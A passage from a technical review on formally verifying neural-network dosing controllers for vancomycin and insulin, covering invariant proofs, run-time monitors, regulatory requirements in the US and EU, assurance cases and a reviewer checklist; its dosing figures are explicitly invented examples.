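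With a linear model, the controller was safe in three of the six ranges. When Tran and colleagues added a tiny friction term, simulations found unsafe runs in all six. The network had learned from data generated by the linear model, and they warn that real systems always differ from the simulation. The difference is probably much larger in medicine, because insulin sensitivity varies between patients and changes with exercise and illness. A reachability proof for a glucose controller should therefore cover ranges of physiological parameters as well as starting states, which makes the reachable sets larger from the first step.

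Reachability tools are also limited in how long a period they can cover. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that they rarely go beyond a few hundred steps. With five-minute steps, a night of glucose control fits within that limit, but a week takes 2,016 steps.

### Vancomycert and a proof without a time limit

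An invariant is a condition that, if it holds at one dose, must also hold at the next, and so at every dose after that. Using one avoids the need to follow the system step by step. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses an invariant to verify a neural network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections. Too much vancomycin in the blood can damage the kidneys, and too little may fail to cure the infection.

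They use a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single volume of fluid. After a swallowed dose D, the concentration in the blood at time t is

C(D, t) = D·ka / (V·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

Here ka is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, ke the rate at which it eliminates it, and V the volume. The concentration rises while absorption is faster than elimination, peaks at time t\* = ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke), and then falls. Substituting t\* into the equation and simplifying gives the peak for each unit of dose:

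P = e^(−ke·t\*) / V

The invariant is that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak stays at or below a ceiling. If c is the current concentration and f(c) the dose that the network chooses, this means

c + P·f(c) ≤ ceiling

The exponentials depend only on the patient, so P is a fixed number when the verifier runs. The rest of the condition is linear in the dose, so Marabou can check it.

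In an invented example with ka = 1 per hour, ke = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, the concentration from a dose peaks after about 2.6 hours, and each milligram adds at most 0.0155 mg/L. A patient at 10 mg/L with a ceiling of 20 mg/L may therefore receive at most 10/0.0155, or about 646 mg. The true peak after that dose would be only about 18 mg/L, because the drug already in the blood keeps falling while the new dose is absorbed. Twelve hours after the dose, the patient is at 7.3 mg/L, so the next dose may be at most about 818 mg.

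The remaining work is to prove that a network which satisfies this condition keeps the patient below the ceiling for as long as treatment lasts. Sirman and colleagues wrote this proof in Rocq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument written by a person. It goes by induction on the number of doses:

1. The first dose satisfies the condition, so the concentration stays at or below the ceiling until the second.
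2. Suppose the concentration has stayed at or below the ceiling up to some later dose. Doses are at least t\* apart, so every earlier dose has passed its peak and its contribution can only fall.
3. The new dose adds at most P·f(c) to a concentration that would otherwise fall from c. By the condition, the total stays at or below the ceiling until the next dose, where the same argument applies.

No enclosure passes from one dose to the next, so no error builds up. The proof also works for any positive, unequal ka and ke.

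### Which patients and networks the proof covers

The network has five inputs (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units. Sirman and colleagues trained it on simulated records of 50 patients, in which a set of rules chose a dose every 12 hours for 24 days. The check covers ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kg, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and every concentration from zero to the ceiling. The researchers did not evaluate how well the network treats an infection, because they built it only to demonstrate the method.

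They also give no values of ka, ke, V or the ceiling for any patient. The Rocq proof works for all such values, but Marabou's check uses one set at a time. Within one check, a person of 50 kg and a person of 100 kg have the same volume V, because letting V depend on weight would make the condition nonlinear. The developer therefore has to run the check again for each patient. One check could cover a whole population if it used the highest plausible ka and the lowest plausible ke and V, since these give the highest peak, but the resulting limits would be lower than most patients need.

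Daggitt and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, present the drug case as an example of a general method. The method splits a claim about a device into two parts. A verifier checks that the network has a certain property, and a person proves in a theorem prover that any controller with this property keeps the system safe. The developer writes the property once in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for training, for the verifier Marabou and for the theorem prover. In earlier work by Teuber and colleagues, people had to join the two parts by hand. Daggitt and colleagues used the safety property to train a network with the same layer sizes, and verified with Marabou that the network satisfies it. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long.

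The file that Vehicle exports to Rocq does give one set of parameters: ka = 4.5, ke = 3.5, a volume of 10, a ceiling of 30 and an interval of 2 between doses. It gives no units. If the rates are per hour, the body would eliminate half of the absorbed drug every 12 minutes, so the values look like placeholders.

The printed command for running Marabou swaps the file's values for ka and ke, which lowers the peak per unit of dose from 0.0415 to 0.0323. A network that passed with the swapped values could choose a dose that raises the peak to about 39 in a patient with the file's values, above the ceiling of 30. The mismatch is probably only a misprint, because Vehicle stores the parameters when it runs the check so that both halves of the proof can use them. It still shows why a reviewer should compare the parameters in both halves.

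### Assumptions behind the drug proof

A controller that never gives any drug satisfies the safety condition, since c + 0 is at or below the ceiling. The published version requires a dose above zero, but only because of a limitation in how Marabou handles strict inequalities. A constant dose of 0.0005 would pass and still fail to treat the patient. A developer can add a minimum dose, such as 300 mg whenever the concentration is below 5 mg/L and the patient has a fever. Doctors would have to supply the numbers, but the same verifier can check this requirement because it is also linear in the dose.

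Under the workaround for Marabou, the network must output a dose below 0.001 in the top 1% of the concentration range, and the proof treats that dose as zero. But any positive dose at the ceiling would break the invariant, so the device's software must discard doses below 0.001.

The drug's route into the body is a more serious problem. The equation describes a swallowed dose that is absorbed gradually, but vancomycin is poorly absorbed from the gut, and hospitals give it through a vein for severe infections. IVTeam's *Vancomycin concentration-time curves in ICU patients* summarises a study of 401 intensive-care patients who received it intravenously. When a dose is injected all at once, the concentration immediately rises by its maximum amount, D/V. In the example above, that is 0.02 mg/L per milligram, so the dose limit for a patient starting at 10 mg/L falls from 646 to 500 mg, and injecting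 646 mg would raise the concentration to about 23 mg/L. Spreading the dose over an hour raises the limit only to about 525 mg. The condition would still be linear in the dose, but the model and the part of the Rocq proof that locates the peak would have to change. Sirman and colleagues claim that their case study applies to any oral drug, which seems reasonable where this simple model fits, but it does not cover the usual intravenous treatment with vancomycin.

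The theorem also has a gap for patients who already have some of the drug in their blood, because its running total counts only the doses the controller has given. In the example, the patient who started at 10 mg/L is at 7.3 mg/L after 12 hours, and 3.0 mg/L of that comes from the drug present at the start. The theorem's controller would receive a value of 4.3 mg/L and could give about 1,012 mg, which would raise the real concentration to about 21 mg/L. A device that measures the blood directly would avoid this error, and adding the leftover drug to the total would repair the theorem if that drug's concentration has already peaked. If measurement error can make the concentration read 2 mg/L too low, the developer should lower the ceiling in the check by 2 mg/L.

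Elimination in this model is proportional to the concentration, so adding up the contributions of the doses gives the exact total. Both papers describe the running total as an overestimate because the body clears a drug faster when there is more of it, but proportional elimination already includes that effect, so the total has no safety margin from it.

*Vancomycert* also wrongly states that the fraction in the equation for C and the difference between the exponentials are both negative when ke is smaller than ka. They are both positive in that case, for example when ka = 1 and ke = 0.1, and both negative when ka is smaller. Their product is positive either way. The signs matter because the verifier uses rounded values of the exponentials, and the rounding must never make the peak look lower than it is. The specification in the appendix rounds in the correct direction for both cases, so the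 mistake does not affect the check.

Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the whole proof without Rocq detecting it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have worked on checking Marabou's proofs inside a theorem prover, which would reduce this risk.

### From a drug ceiling to an insulin limit

The same kind of invariant could bound the amount of insulin in a patient's body, because insulin under the skin is also absorbed and then eliminated. It could not bound glucose so easily, since glucose also depends on food, exercise and the liver. With some extra assumptions, though, a similar formula gives a cautious dose limit. If g is the current glucose, S is the most that one unit can lower it, and A is the insulin still active, the device could require

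g − S·(A + dose) ≥ 70

For a patient at 180 mg/dL with S = 40 and one unit still active, the limit is 1.75 units. The device can enforce it by reducing any larger dose to the limit, which requires no proof about the neural network. The developer only has to verify the few lines of code that do this, along with the values they use.

This limit would not fully protect the runner in the earlier example, because it assumes that only insulin lowers glucose. It is also too strict at meals, since it ignores the rise in glucose from food. A device could add an allowance for carbohydrate that the user enters, but if the user overestimated the meal, the limit would then permit too much insulin.

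### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor checks each proposed dose while the device is in use and can reduce or block it. Unlike a proof completed before the device reaches the patient, it can respond to that patient's reactions.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained controllers on simulated patients, using eight learning methods designed to keep glucose within safety limits. The controllers often broke those limits when treating patients they had not been trained on. The researchers then added a monitor that forecasts glucose for each of the controller's preferred doses and makes doses with dangerous forecasts less likely to be chosen. With two of the strongest methods, the monitor increased the time that glucose stayed in range by 13 to 14%.

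A developer has to verify this monitor as well. It gives a dangerous dose a finite penalty, so the controller can still choose that dose with a small probability. When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the monitor blocks all insulin and recommends sugar, whatever the forecast. But between 60 and 80 mg/dL, it switches its forecasts off, because small forecast errors in that range led it to recommend sugar too often. The unverified controller therefore decides alone in a range that includes mild hypoglycaemia.

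The monitor's forecasts come from a learned model that combines a transformer with neural differential equations, and this model can have the same fault as the networks it guards against. If it predicts that insulin raises glucose, the monitor could approve the doses that are most important to block. The monitor's model must therefore also meet the requirement on the direction of insulin's effect. A developer could use a small monotone network for the monitor, even if the controller uses a larger model that nobody can verify.

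*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes a monitor that also allows for forecast error, using conformal calibration. This method measures past errors and sets a margin wide enough to have covered a chosen share of them, such as 95%. The monitor then reduces or rejects doses that could lead to low glucose within that margin. In a simulator, the complete system lowered the risk of hypoglycaemia by more than 60% compared with other controllers. The margin is reliable only while new errors resemble the old ones. Kwon and colleagues note that such guarantees often do not extend to changed conditions, such as a new patient whose body responds differently.

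A monitor that reads the same sensor as the controller can also fail at the same time, because sensor noise can affect both. Chen and colleagues recount an earlier test of a controller that shuts off the pump when it predicts low glucose. A search found patterns of sensor noise that made its forecasts wrong and prevented the shutoff.

Even with perfect readings, a monitor can act too late. If three units of insulin are still active and each lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, glucose will fall by another 120 mg/dL, so stopping the pump at 100 mg/dL will not prevent a severe low. Backward reachability can help choose when to act. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that this method works back in time from a target set to identify the states from which safety is guaranteed. The monitor has to act before the patient leaves those states, so its trigger must depend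 on both glucose and active insulin.

The monitor's response must be safe too. Stopping insulin is the right response to predicted low glucose, but a patient with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin for too long can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A monitor that blocked every dose would pass any test that checked only for low glucose. The developer must also verify when the monitor allows insulin again, and what it does if the sensor has not recovered by then.

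## The case for and against requiring formal checks of medical devices

Developers can already choose to prove that a dosing network responds to insulin in the right direction. A regulator could require such a proof before approving a device. The case for requiring one depends on how much it adds to the simulations, trials and dose limits that developers already use.

### Arguments for a requirement

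Wrong forecasts do the most harm on inputs that are rare in test data. In the simulated records of Bagheri and colleagues, only 0.11% of about 230,000 glucose readings were low, or about 21 hours out of 800 days. An error of 30 mg/dL on every low reading would have raised the network's RMSE only from 3.0 to about 3.2 mg/dL, far below the study's limit of 12.

A clinical trial can't safely give extra insulin to people whose glucose is already low. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for testing extreme cases on a laboratory rig instead of on patients. A proof covers these cases without putting anyone at risk.

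In their 2019 survey, Kushner and colleagues argue for exhaustive analysis because an artificial pancreas runs day and night without expert supervision, through meals, exercise and component failures that its designers did not foresee. They want developers to analyse as many of these conditions as possible before many people depend on the device.

Faults also do less harm when they are found early. If a verifier finds a counterexample before release, the developer has to retrain the network, which took about 11 minutes for Kushner's small networks. Faults found after release can kill people. Bird and colleagues describe a recent recall of glucose sensors that gave falsely low readings, so that high glucose went unnoticed for days. The reports included 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths. A proof about a network would not have caught a sensor fault, so the recall is only an example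 of the harm that can result from finding a fault late.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that any list of properties is incomplete. Many dangerous faults lie outside the network, as in the sensor recall. In another example, from the 2019 survey, the pump fails to report a manual bolus to the algorithm, which then underestimates the active insulin and may give too much. According to Kushner and colleagues, people in the field know of harmful events in past trials that involved faulty connections between components, but academic papers rarely discuss them. Supporters of proofs can reply that no kind of evidence covers everything, and that a proof rules out one fault completely. That is a good reason to add proofs to other tests, but it does not show that a developer with limited time should work on a proof before checking the sensor and the pump connection.

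A property can also be wrong, because physiological facts have exceptions and people make mistakes when they write them down. Bagheri and colleagues list ten detailed requirements for an insulin controller. One of them, as printed, has the controller give additional insulin while glucose is below a target level. This is probably a slip for "above", since another requirement suspends dosing when glucose is low. A verifier would not catch the error, and a regulator that adopted the requirement would spread the mistake to every device. But because the requirement is written down, a clinician can quickly spot the error. A regulator could also limit the risk by requiring models to obey only the best-supported fact, that insulin lowers glucose.

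The limited reach of verifiers is a more practical objection. The 2019 survey, whose authors favour formal methods, admits that these methods had remained "mostly irrelevant" to the development of artificial pancreases. It gives three reasons:

- Realistic simulations are slow, and covering every unusual case takes too many of them.
- The methods that could analyse models learned from patient data handled only simple linear ones.
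- Engineers and clinicians need to know what caused a violation, and the tools explain this poorly.

Verifiers have improved since then, but they still cannot prove a realistic glucose property for large recurrent networks or transformers. Requiring a proof would therefore keep most of these models out of dosing devices. It is unclear whether patients would lose much. The two-layer recurrent networks of Ibrahim and colleagues forecast glucose an hour ahead less accurately than repeating the latest reading did, so a larger model is not necessarily better. Sign constraints also guarantee, without a verifier, that the predictions of a feedforward network of any size move in the right direction. A trial comparing patients' glucose under a large unverified model and a small verified one would settle the question.

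Trials and simulators already test the whole device, whereas a proof about one network does not. Developers typically test a controller on virtual patients and then on people in hospitals, in supervised hotels or camps, and finally at home. They can also search a simulator for failures. The survey describes such a search on an insulin controller rebuilt from published descriptions, which varied the size and timing of meals, the timing of boluses and the sensor error (up to 20 mg/dL). The search found failures that a proof about a glucose forecast would not have revealed. In some runs, glucose rose above 300 mg/dL or stayed high for more than three hours. In others, the pump kept delivering insulin when glucose was at or below 90 mg/dL. The search found no runs in which glucose fell below 70 mg/dL.

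But a search can miss rare failures, and simulators are incomplete. Bird and colleagues call them well established for testing insulin controllers, but note that they do not reproduce the physical behaviour of sensors or the wireless links between components. Their rig pumps real glucose solution past a commercial sensor, which feeds an insulin controller and a simulated patient. When they made the sensor's readings falsely high, the controller gave more insulin. A controller whose model met every physiological requirement would do the same, because more insulin is the right response to the readings it receives. Proofs, simulations and hardware tests find different faults, so none can replace the others.

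A certificate may also lead people to trust a model too much. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) names automation bias as a hazard of closed-loop devices, defining it as users' tendency to believe information from automation without verifying it. Reviewers and doctors could accept the word "verified" just as uncritically. M3, the network that Kushner's team proved monotone, still had an RMSE of 46 mg/dL. The best protection is to state exactly what the proof covers and to report the forecast error beside it.

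The objections are strongest against a long mandatory list of properties. They are weaker against a single requirement for networks that choose insulin doses without a person's approval. The developer would have to show that the network gets the direction of insulin's effect right. A regulator could accept sign constraints or a verifier's proof as evidence or, for larger models, a dose-response audit combined with an independent dose limit. A network that only raises alarms could reasonably face a lighter requirement, because a person decides what to do next.

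### What US regulators ask

FDA's 2023 guidance covers devices that use sensor readings to adjust a physiological variable automatically, including insulin delivery systems. Its chapter on testing before human trials covers animal tests, analytical assessments, fully virtual tests, and tests that connect real hardware to a simulated patient. A conformance proof would fit most naturally among the analytical assessments. However, FDA says the guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. It advises developers of learned control algorithms to discuss their design and test plan with the agency through its Q-Submission process, which gives feedback before a formal application. Developers would therefore discuss the evidence for a neural dosing network with FDA case by case.

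More general advice exists only as a draft. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what developers should include in an application and how to manage risk over a device's life. It was still marked "not for implementation" in July 2026, and FDA lists the final version among the lower-priority items on its agenda.

FDA has finished its guidance on planned changes to a model, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A developer submits such a plan with the original application. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan describes which changes the developer will make to the device and how the developer will assess them. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application.

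The FDA issued guidance for artificial pancreases in 2012. Its most important requirement, according to Bagheri and colleagues, is that the device must not make episodes of low or high glucose more frequent or more severe. This requirement concerns patients' outcomes, and developers can show with a trial that a device meets it.

FDA guidance is not legally binding, so none of these documents can require a formal proof. US quality-system rules are binding and, since February 2026, have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which governs how a company manages design and production but does not prescribe a method for checking neural networks. A developer who wants the FDA to count a proof as evidence can raise it in a Q-Submission.

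### European law and international standards

In the European Union, a dosing device that uses AI falls under two laws. The Medical Devices Regulation already requires software developers to follow the state of the art in risk management, verification and validation. The AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices now start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

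The delay is partly because the technical standards meant to show developers how to comply are late. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust but does not require formal proof. Until the standards are published, it is unclear how much weight European assessors will give such a proof.

The amendments also narrow the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The developer must now intend the component to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A monitor that blocks dangerous doses meets this definition. A developer might describe a glucose predictor's purpose as automation, which the European Union excludes from the definition, but the predictor could still be high-risk if it is itself a regulated medical device.

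Industry has objected to the overlap between the AI Act and medical device law. MedTech Europe (2026), a trade association, wanted medical devices to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. It objected to parallel obligations, not formal proofs, but a proof requirement added to existing tests could meet similar resistance. The July 2026 amendments kept medical devices under the AI Act's high-risk requirements but let the European Commission limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. In December 2025, the Commission had also proposed a separate change to device law that might remove medical devices from the high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026).

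Three international standards are also relevant:

- IEC 62304 sets out processes for developing and maintaining medical device software.
- ISO 14971 covers risk management. A developer could list a wrong-signed response to insulin as a possible cause of harm and offer a proof as evidence of having controlled it.
- ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Robustness differs from conformance, but similar solvers can check both.

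The first two let the developer choose other evidence. The third explains how to use formal methods but does not require makers of medical devices to use them.

Requiring formal checks of neural dosing networks might affect few current products. In 2022, Bagheri and colleagues listed four commercial artificial pancreases with US or European approval (Medtronic's MiniMed series, Control-IQ, Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX). They described Control-IQ's forecast as a simple linear regression and said researchers had begun to explore neural networks. In a linear model, the signs of the coefficients show the direction of insulin's effect. The list does not show whether any manufacturer has since adopted a neural network for dosing.

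### How a proof enters an assurance case

A proof about a network becomes useful to a reviewer when it supports a claim about the device. An assurance case sets out that connection as a structured argument, with evidence at the end of each branch. FDA suggested that makers of infusion pumps submit one in guidance from 2014. Bagheri and colleagues wrote such a case for a controller that relies on learned glucose predictions. They split its safety into two claims:

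1. The glucose predictor is safe and effective.
2. Assuming that its predictions are accurate, the control algorithm chooses safe and effective doses.

This split lets one team examine the control algorithm without analysing the network inside the predictor. If the developer replaces the network, the second claim still holds as long as the new network meets the same assumption. Bagheri and colleagues develop the first claim in detail and give evidence for parts of it.

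| Claim | Evidence offered | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The control algorithm doses safely if predictions are accurate | None, because the study concentrates on the predictor | How it doses when predictions are wrong |
| The predictor is accurate | RMSE of 3.03 mg/dL | Accuracy on real patients |
| The predictor obeys physiology | Results from two verifiers | Thresholds that do not depend on the network's results |
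| The formulas express the requirements | The researchers call the match exact | Several formulas say something different from the words |
| The training data are suitable | A review against a list of data requirements | Exercise, older people and people over 118 kg |
| The predictor works safely inside the device | None, because the researchers left this branch undeveloped | Monitoring and safe responses to failure |

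The claim about the formulas is easy to overlook, but the physiological evidence depends on it.

A conformance proof also cannot justify assuming that a model's predictions are accurate. Suppose a control algorithm keeps predicted glucose at or above 100 mg/dL, 30 above the danger level of 70. If M3's errors were normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation equal to its RMSE of 46 mg/dL, true glucose would be more than 30 below the forecast about a quarter of the time. The proof that M3 responds to insulin in the right direction would still be valid.

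A better argument replaces "accurate" with the specific facts the developer has shown. For example, the developer might show that extra insulin never raises the predicted glucose, and that forecasts are at most 30 mg/dL too high in 95% of tests on the intended patients. The developer must then show that the control algorithm is safe with any predictor that meets those two conditions, and that the device has another safeguard for the remaining 5%.

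Each claim must also name the patient or population it covers. The simulated study treats its virtual children, adolescents and adults as one population. A developer could not use the study's evidence for a device meant for older people, even if the network passed every check. A claim about a personalised model should name the person, the version of the model and the period the training data came from.

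### Retraining, personalisation and drift

A verifier's proof applies to one set of weights, so it no longer applies when the developer retrains the network or adapts it to a patient. The proof still holds for the network after a change in the patient, but it can become less useful.

| Evidence | After the weights change | After insulin sensitivity changes |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's proof of direction | Lapses | Still holds |
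| Sign-constrained network | Holds if the new weights keep the required signs | Still holds |
| Verifier's proof of a minimum effect | Lapses | True of the network, but the minimum may no longer suit the patient |
| Output wrapper around a trusted model | Holds if the trusted model and the limits stay the same | Holds, but the trusted model may no longer match the patient |
| Dose-response audit | Lapses | The recorded responses still stand, but their size needs a new comparison |
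| Proof about the closed loop | The part about the network lapses | Lapses if the new sensitivity is outside the assumed range |

Fixed dose limits are also vulnerable to drift. The limit in the previous section allowed 1.75 more units for a patient at 180 mg/dL with one unit still active, assuming that each unit lowers glucose by at most 40 mg/dL. If the patient becomes more sensitive and each unit lowers it by 50, the same dose could bring glucose down to about 43 mg/dL instead of 70, even though the software is enforcing its formula correctly.

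Developers can respond to drift by updating the model during use. Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Staying Alive*, tested this on a simulated patient with type 2 diabetes whose insulin sensitivity fell from 0.5 to 0.3 over a year, a larger change than they expect in practice. After each new data point, their method adjusts either all of the network's 1,574 weights and biases or only those that contribute most to the error. It achieved lower errors than conventional retraining and took less time. But they judged the method by error and speed, which don't show whether an update has reversed the predicted effect of insulin.

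A model can also learn from faulty data when it is updated. In the same study, an oil refinery model adapted to a broken sensor, and Hammond and colleagues conclude that updating requires fault detection. A glucose model could adapt to false lows from a sensor that the patient is lying on. Retraining on a device's own logs also brings back the confounding between high insulin and high glucose. Kushner and colleagues add that a new device can change when people eat and exercise, so the new records may differ from the old ones in unplanned ways.

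How long it takes to repeat a proof depends mostly on the network and the method. The slowest proof in the simulated study took 16 days, so repeating it for 1,000 personalised networks would take one computer about 44 years. If each network instead needed seven proofs of two minutes each, all 1,000 would take less than ten days. A model that updates every five minutes would need 288 rounds of proof a day, which is realistic only if each round finishes well within five minutes. Sign constraints suit such models better because checking the signs of the weights after every update takes almost no time.

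A predetermined change control plan could make these checks a condition of every update. The developer would train the new version separately, repeat the proofs and the audit, test its accuracy on recent data, and install it only if it passed every check. If the new version failed, the device would keep the old one for a limited time and then switch to a simpler controller, because the old version may no longer fit the patient. In its draft guidance, FDA also expects developers to monitor devices in use for drift, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. An assurance case for a model that keeps learning would have to change with the model, and Bagheri and colleagues list building such a case as an open problem.

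### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can put these questions to a developer who claims that a dosing model conforms to physiology:

1. **What fact does the property express?** Ask for the clinical sentence, the formula, and examples that the formula accepts and rejects. A clinician should have reviewed all three.
2. **Does the property compare two doses?** A limit on a single prediction is not enough.
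3. **Would a model that ignores insulin pass?** If so, ask for a minimum response to insulin and the source of that number.
4. **Which inputs does the claim cover?** The domain should include low glucose, sensor errors and several doses close together. Ask how many recorded histories fall outside it.
5. **Which patients does the claim cover?** Compare them with the people in the training data and with those who will use the device.
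6. **What failed along the way?** Ask for every failed check, and for any change to the property, the thresholds or the domain that followed.
7. **How strong is the evidence?** Find out whether it is a proof for every input in the domain, a probabilistic guarantee or a set of passed tests. Results of "unknown" and timeouts do not count as passes.
8. **Can someone else repeat the check?** Ask for the network file, the property file and the verifier's version. A second verifier should agree, and both should detect a violation planted on purpose.
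9. **Does the device run the network that the developer checked?** Compare the stored weights, and ask how the analysis allows for rounding.
10. **Does the claim cover the whole forecast?** If the model feeds its predictions back in as inputs, a proof for one step may not hold for several.
11. **What does the control algorithm assume?** The developer should have shown exactly those facts about the predictor, including the size of its errors.
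12. **What protects the patient when the forecast is wrong?** Look for dose limits, sensor checks and a safe response to failure, and for evidence that each one works.
13. **When does the claim expire?** The developer should name the changes in the model, the device or the patient that require a new check, and the person responsible for running it.
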